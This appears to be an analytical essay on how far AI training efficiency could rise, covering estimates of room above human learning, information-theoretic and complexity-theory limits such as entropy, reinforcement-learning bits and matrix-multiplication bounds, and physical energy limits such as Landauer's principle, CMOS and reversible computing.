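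Another reader objected that the paper gave no evidence for any particular ceiling. If better data could be worth 300×, the reader asked, why not 3,000× or 3,000,000×? Known physical limits barely restrict the answer. The reader also worried that people would see a 40-page paper with equations and simulations and assume the evidence for its inputs was equally rigorous. A further comment called this kind of estimate almost circular, because the number of orders of magnitude available depends on unanswered questions about the nature of intelligence and computation.

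Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the model, and noted that Lukas Finnveden had made a similar point in another comment. He thought a week of research and interviews could improve the figures substantially. The paper now states that its estimate of the limits involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

But he rejected the claim that the paper had no evidence about the limits. Readers can see roughly where the numbers for data, study time and human variation come from. He also thought the interviews were informative, because they might have turned up no significant improvements beyond the brain but turned up several that could be large.

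This defence supports the bottom of the range better than the top. A list of plausible improvements is reasonable evidence that some improvement beyond the brain is possible, even if most of the numbers are wrong. But it can't rule out that someone will find an improvement missing from the list, or that better data could be worth 3,000×. The ceiling of 10 OOMs has almost no support beyond the authors' sense that more would be surprising.

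### Other published figures

Two other publications from the same organisation give similar totals. Forethought's March 2025 research note starts from a projected GPT-6 that learns 5 OOMs less efficiently than humans. It adds Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs, for a total of 9 to 15, and uses the midpoint of 12. This total covers only training efficiency, and according to the note, other kinds of improvement would probably raise it somewhat.

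Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published on the same day, gives about 13 OOMs in its summary and about 12 in its main text, without explaining the difference. It equates this with four jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or roughly 3 OOMs per jump. Both publications take their estimate of the room for improvement beyond the brain from Davidson and Houlden's work, so their similar totals don't independently support that estimate.

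*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also calls it fairly plausible that AI systems will improve their own software rapidly but that progress will slow after about 3 OOMs. The limit could still be 12 OOMs away, since research can become too difficult long before reaching it.

Forethought reports that Erdil and Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Their doubt is about how far AI systems could keep progress accelerating, so someone could share it and still believe that slower research would eventually gain many more orders of magnitude.

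*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, projects recent trends forward. It multiplies yearly gains of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from higher investment and 3× from better algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10× a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow by 10 orders of magnitude in a decade. Better algorithms would contribute 3¹⁰, or 4.8 orders of magnitude. If algorithmic gains were instead 6× a year, a rate the report also cites, they would contribute 7.8.

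Both figures are below 9 OOMs, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for the AI of 2025, so if that range is right, the trend could continue for a decade without reaching the limit. But Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows when obstacles will start to slow AI research by AI systems, and that current methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the 2020s.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes and disputes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, that the brain's software for general intelligence is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. That would leave room for at least 2 orders of magnitude of improvement. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain's energy efficiency is about half a million times below the thermodynamic limit for computation. He argues that the software is also far from its limit, because evolution has had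 much less time to improve it than to improve neurons, which are far older.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that Yudkowsky misunderstands the energy limit, because synapses perform a kind of operation that needs far more energy than he assumes. If so, evolution did better with neurons than he thinks, and his analogy gives less reason to expect the brain's software to be poor. That wouldn't show that the software is close to its limit, because energy per operation is separate from the number of operations needed to learn something, and the analogy includes no measurement of that number.

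These figures measure several different things, so averaging them would be a mistake.

| Source | OOMs | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | 4–10 | Room above human learning |
| The same paper | 6–16 | Room above an AI trained with 10²⁸ FLOP that can replace AI researchers |
| The same paper | 9–19 | Room above the AI of 2025 |
| Research note, Forethought | about 12 | Room above a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP |
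| *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought | about 12 or 13 | Room above a human-level AI trained with 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Erdil and Barnett | 1 or less | Progress before a software intelligence explosion ends |
| Genewein and colleagues | 4.8 | Ten years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year |
| Yudkowsky | at least 2 | Room above the brain's software |

The choice of starting point alone can change an estimated total by several orders of magnitude (OOMs). If the first AI able to replace AI researchers took 10²⁶ FLOP to train instead of 10²⁸, the gap between its learning efficiency and a human's would shrink by 2 OOMs, and Davidson and Houlden's total would fall to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Their estimate of the possible improvement beyond human efficiency would stay the same.

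### How the totals compare with past gains

All of Forethought's totals are far larger than any efficiency gain in AI's history, which Davidson and Houlden give as a reason for scepticism. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency for GPT-2 rose by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and they don't know of a much larger gain over any period.

For language models, estimates over a longer period, from 2012 to 2023, are somewhat higher. The statistical estimate is 4.3 OOMs, and Gundlach and colleagues' partial reconstruction of it comes to 3.5. Hernandez and Brown measured a smaller gain in image recognition, 1.6 OOMs over seven years. A gain of 6 OOMs, the bottom of the 6–16 range, would be about 45 times larger than the highest of these estimates.

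One objection is that these are mostly reductions in the compute needed for a fixed ability, while the totals refer to more ability from fixed compute. Davidson said he knew of no data on the second kind of gain. He suggested training the best model possible today with the compute used to train GPT-2 or GPT-3, then working out how much compute the methods of that time would have needed to match it.

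Ho's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 comes close to such a test, since the two models used about the same training compute. His result of 2× to 5× a year compounds to 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs over the roughly five years between them, though some of this may come from distillation. The gains in ability at fixed compute therefore look about as large as the reductions in compute, and well short of 6 OOMs.

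A short record of smaller gains doesn't rule out larger ones. Davidson and Houlden translate their range into 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, but that pace includes growth in physical compute. At 3× a year from algorithms alone, 6 OOMs would take about 13 years and 16 OOMs about 34.

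## Limits from information theory and computational complexity

Forethought's estimates of how much algorithms can still improve depend largely on judgement. Mathematicians can prove limits that hold for every algorithm, including those not yet invented. But these limits apply to narrower things than intelligence, such as how well anyone can predict a sequence or how few steps a particular calculation can take.

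### Entropy and prediction

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined entropy in 1948 as a measure of how unpredictable a source of data is. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Someone who gives heads a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.47 bits per toss (a loss is in bits when its logarithms use base 2). Giving heads 50% raises the loss to 1 bit, and an overconfident 99% raises it to 0.68. For any source of data,

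average loss = H + D

where H is the entropy and D is the penalty for any difference between the predicted probabilities and the true ones. D is never negative, so no predictor can have an average loss below H, however much compute it uses.

For text, the irreducible loss in the corrected Chinchilla formula, 2.6 bits per token, is an estimate of H. The predicted loss for Chinchilla itself is 2.8 bits. The remaining 0.2 bits could include much of what separates a mediocre reasoner from an excellent one, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Anyone who can solve a hard mathematics problem can predict the token that gives its answer with near certainty, but such tokens are too rare to affect the average much.

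Entropy also does not measure computation. The digits of π have zero entropy because a short program generates them all, but a predictor still has to run that program. The entropy of text therefore limits how good predictions can become, but not how little compute a model could use to make them.

### How much a learner can gain from one example

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares pretraining with reinforcement learning. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token it reads. Once it knows how common each token is, the maximum falls to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can predict most of the text, the next token offers about 3 bits.

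In reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, the model generates a long chain of reasoning and then receives a pass-or-fail result. That result carries at most 1 bit of information, no matter how many tokens the model generated.

| Type of training | Tokens per result | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pretraining, later on | 1 | about 3 bits |
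| Reinforcement learning, long reasoning | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, tasks that take people 1.5 hours | about 1 million | under 0.000001 bits |

The figure of 10,000 tokens fits DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics exam, while a later version of the model used 23,000. The figure of a million is Ord's guess, based on tests in which METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task. By these numbers, late pretraining provides 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

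A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

At a 99% success rate, that is only 0.08 bits, so training a model to be more reliable at tasks it can already do is especially slow by this measure.

Ord notes that these are upper limits and that a model may learn much less than either allows. He also says that much of the information in web text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. The Chinchilla formula supports this objection. If 2.6 of the 2.8 bits in each token are inherently unpredictable, only about 0.2 bits reflect patterns that help a model predict other text. The advantage of pretraining would then be more than ten times smaller than the table suggests.

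A learner may also need very little new information to improve a lot. A million pass-or-fail results carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, yet reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the large difference in capability between GPT-4o and o3. The rules of Go fit in a few kilobytes, and AlphaZero became superhuman at the game by playing against itself. Everything it learned followed from the rules, but working that out took a great deal of computation.

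Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks they practise and does little for their other abilities. DeepMind's early Go program, for example, could not play tic-tac-toe. He expects models that rely more on reinforcement learning to gain fewer abilities that their developers did not train for. The limit on information doesn't prove this hypothesis, but the hypothesis would explain how so few bits could produce such large gains on benchmarks.

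The low figures also suggest that more detailed feedback could make training more efficient. A grader that marked each of 20 steps in a solution as right or wrong could supply up to 20 bits instead of 1 for the same reasoning. It is not yet known how much of that information a model could use.

### Storing facts

A model can't recall more facts than its parameters can hold. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), trained models on random sequences, which a model can only memorise, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could hold roughly 18 to 32 gigabytes.

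Ord's rougher estimate for GPT-4 doesn't show that the model learned most of the information available in its training text. He assumes 10¹² parameters of about 30 bits each and 10¹³ training tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token, the same as the information available from each token late in pretraining. But 30 bits is the raw size of a parameter, not the amount of knowledge it holds. At 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter, the model could store only 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token.

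Dividing the information a model must store by the information in each token gives the minimum amount of text it needs. A model that has to learn 140 billion bits, at 3 bits per token, must train on at least 47 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 30 times as many. This limit therefore leaves room to cut the text by about 1.5 OOMs, or by more if the model can do without some of the facts.

Storing facts doesn't set a similar minimum for compute. An ordinary Transformer needs more compute per token as it gains parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model largely avoids this increase, and a model with a search engine can keep most facts outside its parameters.

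### Universal learning

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that is, in one precise sense, the best possible. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight:

weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

The method gives a 10-bit program 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one, so simpler explanations count for more. It discards every program whose output contradicts the data. The probability of each possible next symbol is then the share of the remaining weight held by programs that predict it.

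Over any sequence, however long, the total loss of Solomonoff's method exceeds that of any other predictor a computer can run by no more than about K bits, where K is the length of the other predictor's program. For example, if an excellent predictor of human text fitted into one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, the loss of Solomonoff's method would be at most about 0.006 bits per token higher, averaged over the 1.4 trillion tokens that Chinchilla was trained on. When Chinchilla finished training, its loss was still about 0.2 bits per token above the estimated entropy of the text.

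But no computer can run Solomonoff's method. Some programs run forever without producing the next symbol, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A time limit on each program would get around this, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, which is too many to run. The method shows how little data a learner could need with unlimited compute, so it doesn't tell us the least compute a learner could need.

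In 1973, Leonid Levin found a method for solving any problem whose answers are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and checks whatever they produce. Its running time is within a constant factor of the fastest possible program's. That constant is roughly 2 to the power of the program's length in bits, or about 10³⁰¹ for a program of 1,000 bits, so the method can be useless in practice even though it is optimal up to a constant factor.

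### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, can seem to rule out general intelligence, because they imply that all learners do equally well on unseen cases if every possible set of answers is equally likely. Suppose there are 1,024 possible cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a learner has seen the answers to 1,000 of them. Under that assumption, each of the other 24 answers is equally likely to be yes or no, so every learner will get 12 of them right on average.

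The theorems depend on that assumption of uniform randomness, under which almost all data would be noise. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length can be compressed by more than 10 bits, because there are too few short programs. Human text is much more compressible. Chinchilla can encode a token in about 2.8 bits, compared with 16 bits without any knowledge of language. In a world with this much structure, some learners can be far better than others on nearly every problem people care about.

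The theorems show that an efficient learner must start with assumptions that suit its problems. Algorithms can improve by starting with better assumptions, and the theorems don't limit how much this could help.

### Minimum amounts of computation

An algorithm solves a problem in at most a certain number of steps. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm for that problem needs at least a certain number. When the two numbers are equal, no algorithm can guarantee fewer steps.

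Information theory limits, for example, how few comparisons an algorithm can use to sort a list. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and comparing two items gives at most 1 bit of information about which order it is, so sorting by comparisons takes at least log₂(n!) of them in the worst case. For a million items, that is 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs at most 18.95 million, so a better algorithm could reduce the worst case by only about 2%.

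This limit applies only to sorting methods that compare items with each other. A program can avoid it by sorting whole numbers by their digits, without comparing any two of them. Every lower bound likewise depends on which steps an algorithm is allowed to take.

For harder problems, lower bounds are far more difficult to prove. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check that quickly. A typical NP problem is satisfiability, the task of finding values for true-or-false variables that meet every condition in a long list. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than to check, but the question was still open in early December 2026.

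A related question fell in November. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of the problem for formulas built from addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from the entries of an n × n table. Anthropic proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

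2^(a × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant a. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

Scott Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. At n = 100, that is about 10³⁰. With base-2 logarithms and a set to 1, the proven minimum at that size would be about 6,000 steps, fewer than it takes to read the table's 10,000 entries. A celebrated lower bound can therefore be far smaller than the number of steps any known method takes.

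Fortnow concludes that the techniques behind this proof can't handle ordinary computation and that P versus NP remains far out of reach. A day later, with nearly the same evidence, Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Which of them is right matters less for the efficiency of AI than one might expect.

### Worst cases, typical cases and approximate answers

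A proof that P ≠ NP would mean that no fast algorithm solves every case of certain problems, but it would not rule out fast algorithms for the cases that come up in practice. For example, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a neural network with just three units can fit a given set of examples is as hard as any problem in NP. Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of parameters. Their data has structure, their networks are larger than they need to be, and they need only a low error rather than a perfect fit.

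Satisfiability is similar. Engineers solve large practical cases with conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses values for the variables, and when it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a rule excluding that combination. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) argues that few real-world problems, apart from code-breaking, still need a proof that P = NP.

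An approximate answer can also take much less computation than an exact one. Suppose a city wants to post guards at crossroads so that every street has a guard at one or both ends. Finding the smallest number of guards is as hard as any problem in NP. But if a planner repeatedly picks a street with no guard at either end and posts one at each, the planner will never use more than twice the minimum.

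Approximation also has limits. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a proof of the unique games conjecture among the results that OpenAI released in October. The conjecture implies that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can beat that factor of two by a fixed amount on every map. This limit too concerns the worst map, and for an ordinary city a program may well get within a few per cent of the best answer.

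Many other supposed limits rested on assumptions. According to Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), theorists had no tools for proving strong lower bounds, so they derived them from unproved hypotheses that nobody was likely to disprove soon. One was the strong form of the exponential time hypothesis. The basic form holds that the time needed to solve satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables.

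In October 2026 OpenAI disproved both forms with an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than any exponential, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. This removed the premise of an argument about language models. In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022), Keles and colleagues had shown that if the strong form were true, a Transformer's attention would have to take time that grows with the square of the text's length, even for approximate results.

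However, removing a theoretical limit doesn't by itself make algorithms faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new satisfiability algorithm differs from trying every possibility only for problems with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a problem.

### Matrix multiplication

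Matrix multiplication is the best test of what such results mean for AI, because it accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in training and running a language model. The ordinary way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen divided each table into four blocks and obtained the product with 7 block multiplications instead of 8. Repeating the method on smaller and smaller blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

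Theorists spent the next half-century lowering this exponent. Many expected it to reach 2, which is the lowest possible value because the answer has n² entries and any method must write them all down. OpenAI reported a method with an exponent of 2.25 in October 2026, and in November it claimed a proof that no method can do better (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

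For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, roughly the scale of those in large language models, the exponents give these totals if each method's constant factor is 1:

| Method | Exponent | Operations at n = 10⁴ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 10¹² | none |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 6× |
| Best result before OpenAI's | 2.371 | 3 × 10⁹ | 330× |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ | 1,000× |
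| The hoped-for limit, now ruled out | 2 | 10⁸ | 10,000× |

A thousandfold saving would be 3 OOMs, not far short of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for language models from 2012 to 2023. But the proof also shows that any exact method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for size n, even if additions aren't counted. At n = 10⁴ that is 5 × 10⁸, so no exact method can reduce the ordinary method's multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000.

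In practice the constants eliminate the saving. If the new method takes c × n^2.25 operations, it beats the ordinary one only when n is larger than c^(4/3). It breaks even at n = 10,000 if c is 1,000, and at n = 100 million if c is a million. At the larger size, a single table would fill 20 petabytes at two bytes per entry.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, worked out an explicit version of the algorithm and describes its constants as enormous. His construction obtains m + 2 products of polynomials from only m multiplications, at the price of slightly longer inputs. Repeating this in enough variables and rounds gives any exponent above

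(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(m − 1)) / log(1 + 2/m)

With m = 10 this is 2.37, about equal to the old record. With m = 100 it is 2.26, and as m grows it approaches 9/4. Getting closer to the limit requires a larger basic pattern, and the saving appears only for tables much larger than the pattern.

Theorists call such algorithms galactic. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, judges in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most of the recent algorithms found by AI are galactic. AI software rarely uses even Strassen's method, which has a small constant. The method replaces one block multiplication with 14 extra block additions, and the extra data movement can take longer than the multiplication it saves. As a result, 50 years of theory have barely reduced the compute that language models need.

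The new lower bound constrains AI just as weakly. It covers exact multiplication of arbitrary tables, but a model doesn't need its multiplication to be exact or to work for every possible table. Mixture-of-experts models already skip much of the multiplication, and a future design might not multiply large tables at all.

### The Fourier transform and the record of classical algorithms

The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has a similar history. The direct method takes about N² operations for N samples. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N. For a million samples, this cuts the number of operations from 10¹² to about 2 × 10⁷, a 50,000-fold reduction.

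For decades, nobody improved on the growth rate of N log N or proved that it was the best possible. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed in November 2026 to have settled the question, with a true minimum of about N times the square root of log N. With a million samples, the factor multiplying N would fall from about 20 to about 4.5, a further saving of at most 4 to 5 times before constants. The proof counts weighted sums of two numbers and ignores the time spent moving data, which dominates the running time of real programs. If the result holds, nearly all the gain available from faster growth rates came in a single step in 1965.

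Multiplying whole numbers of n digits was also thought to require at least n log n steps. OpenAI's October release included a method that goes slightly below this limit. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, notes that most of the surprising results in that release were at least expected to be true, but this one was not expected to be. Experts' belief that an algorithm is optimal is therefore weak evidence that it is. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in two other well-known conjectures, which were believed mainly because many people had tried and failed to beat the proposed limits.

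Experts also underestimated how soon anyone could prove limits. The theorist Bill Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he never considered that someone might prove an exponent of 2.25 optimal for matrix multiplication. Aaronson had expected that proving any lower bound above 2 on the exponent would not be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. More proofs of limits may follow quickly, along with more algorithms that beat supposed limits.

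In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known methods for solving one problem. About half had improved little or not at all since the first method, while 14% had improved so much that they changed what solving the problem could be used for. Between 30% and 43%, depending on the size of the problem, had improved at least as much as computer hardware over the same period.

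These figures describe how running times grow with the size of a problem, so they miss savings from better constants and count algorithms that are faster only on impractically large inputs as full improvements. They still show that a typical rate of algorithmic progress is a poor guide to any one problem. Training a language model could resemble sorting, where the best method came early, or the Fourier transform, where one idea brought nearly all the gain. Recent steady improvement suggests that training has not yet reached a limit like sorting's, but doesn't show how far away one is.

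### Why no theorem gives a minimum for intelligence

Proving a lower bound on the computation a problem requires takes an exact definition of the problem, including its inputs and which outputs are correct. Sorting and matrix multiplication have such definitions, but intelligence doesn't. A fixed exam of 1,000 questions can't serve as the definition, because a program that stores the answers would pass with almost no computation.

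A better definition would cover problems that the system has never seen. The minimum would then depend on which problems are likely to come up, as the no-free-lunch theorems show, and nobody has specified those probabilities for the real world. A worst-case bound wouldn't help much either, since an AI system can be extremely useful while failing on rare, contrived problems. A useful theorem would have to cover typical problems and approximate answers, where lower bounds are hardest to prove.

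Training is a search for good parameters, and no theorem sets a useful minimum on how many operations that search needs. A learner that has to read Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens needs at least one operation for each, or 1.4 × 10¹². Chinchilla's training used over 11 OOMs more than that. Nobody expects any algorithm to get close to one operation per token, but no one has proved a minimum high enough to show whether 2 OOMs of improvement remain or 10.

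## Physical limits on computation

Physics limits how many operations a computer can get from a joule of energy, a second of time or a kilogram of matter. It does not directly limit how much intelligence each operation yields. Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same number of operations to train, so even on a physically perfect chip, Gopher's settings would have used the same energy and produced the worse model. The two kinds of limit apply to different parts of one product:

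effective compute = energy × FLOP per joule × algorithmic efficiency

Better chips raise the middle term and better algorithms raise the last.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases information, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Resetting the bit to 0 leaves it only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Temperature is the energy price of entropy, and at temperature T that gain costs

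E = kT ln 2

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (27°C). In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes the principle as almost a restatement of the definition of temperature, though physicists still argue about how its assumptions apply to real systems.

A colder chip would need less energy to erase each bit, but the energy used for refrigeration would cancel the saving. At 30 kelvin, each erasure would release a tenth of the heat it would at 300 kelvin, but moving that heat into a room at 300 kelvin would multiply it by at least ten. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) makes the same argument about thermal noise.

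Forethought used Landauer's limit to estimate the maximum number of operations per joule. At the limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounded up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. That gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement in energy efficiency, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

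### How many bits an operation erases

The figure of 10 erasures could be wrong in either direction. Digital chips build a multiplication out of simple gates, most of which take two bits and output one. Hamerly and colleagues count one erasure per gate and list five common designs for 8-bit multipliers, which have between 33 and 384 gates. That count lowers the ceiling to between 9 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ multiplications per joule, leaving between 5 and 6 OOMs of possible improvement over today's chips. Additions need fewer gates, so the ceiling for a model's arithmetic as a whole would fall somewhat less.

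But physics doesn't require those gates. When a model multiplies an input by a parameter and adds the product to a running total, the input and the parameter can both stay in memory. Subtracting the product would restore the old total, so the step doesn't have to erase anything. Hamerly and colleagues propose a device that does this arithmetic with light. In simulations of recognising handwritten digits, it needed as little as 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per multiplication and addition, about half of what Landauer's limit implies for the best 8-bit digital multiplier. That figure includes only the energy of the light, and the electronics around it would use far more.

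In *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, Tkachenko (2025) analyses analogue machines in which connected physical elements settle into the answer. For a model with 65 billion parameters, the theoretical minimum energy at the fastest useful speed is about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token. A 16-bit digital chip at Landauer's limit would need about 10⁻⁸ joules, and current hardware uses about 1 joule. The analogue minimum is lower because it depends on the number of physical quantities that have to move, which is far smaller than the number of multiplications they perform. However, the calculation leaves out the Transformer's attention mechanism and the energy for control, memory and error correction. Tkachenko tested it only on a simulated network with 1,510 parameters.

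Forethought's limit of 6.5 orders of magnitude is therefore slightly too high for digital chips that erase bits, but other kinds of computer could in principle exceed it.

### The room left in present chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a technology that represents bits as electric charge and turns most of the energy into heat each time a bit changes. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

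energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Quantity | Range allowed for the best possible chip |
|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N, switches (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance of the wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

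The lowest value of Q is ten times Landauer's limit, because heat would flip bits at random if a chip stored them with much less energy. The lowest N comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at once. The highest N allows for control circuits. Wires probably now use more energy than transistors, because shrinking a transistor reduces the energy needed to switch it but hardly changes the capacitance of a given length of wire.

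Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges and got a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, performed 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. That leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000-fold.

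Rahman finds in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 years. Much of the recent gain comes from using fewer bits per number. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site built with its newer Rubin chips imply 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits, hardly more than the H100, but 2 × 10¹³ at 4 bits. The comparison slightly understates Rubin's efficiency because the site's power also covers cooling and networking.

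Even the CMOS limit would allow very large training runs. With as much energy as the world used in 2021, chips at that limit could perform about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations, a billion times as many as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erased bits, so a computer that never erased any could avoid it. But ordinary arithmetic loses information. If a sum comes to 4, for example, the inputs might have been 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. Landauer saw that a computer could prevent this loss by recording every input, but the records would soon fill its memory.

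In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a solution. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer, then runs the calculation backward until its memory is as it was at the start. This takes twice as long. Riedel estimates that a later version, which needs only modest extra memory, slows the calculation by a factor of at most 2 to 3.

Reversible computing would also require different circuits. A reversible chip raises and lowers its voltages gradually, so that it can recover most of the electrical energy. Riedel argued in 2020 that reversible logic isn't worth using while chips dissipate thousands of times kT per operation, because other losses are much larger than the energy lost to erasure. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such chips, disagrees. In a circuit built to recover its energy, a step that erases information wastes the full switching energy,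 which is about a million times Landauer's limit. Reversible logic could therefore save energy long before chips approach that limit.

The main drawback is speed. The heat from each operation is roughly proportional to how fast the chip runs. At half speed, a chip does half as many operations with half the energy each, so it draws a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the original work for half the power. AI is well suited to this because its arithmetic can be split across many chips. But Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an H100 cost $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At those prices, an operator would spend $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500 on electricity.

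Running a chip very slowly causes a further problem, because transistors leak current even when idle. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, a 2021 paper, explains that this leakage limits how much energy the chip can recover.

The start-up Vaire Computing has built a test chip, Ice River, that used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* in Science News. Michael Frank, who helped develop the chip, had said earlier in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* that reversible computing needed better devices, circuits and design tools, and that a changeover to it might take decades even after researchers had solved the fundamental problems. He knew of no basic limit on how little energy a reversible operation could use at a given speed, but thought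 there might be one.

### The brain's energy efficiency

The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, that is about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule.

| System or limit | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Today's chips, 8-bit (Forethought) | 10¹³ |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ |
| CMOS limit, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| CMOS limit, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
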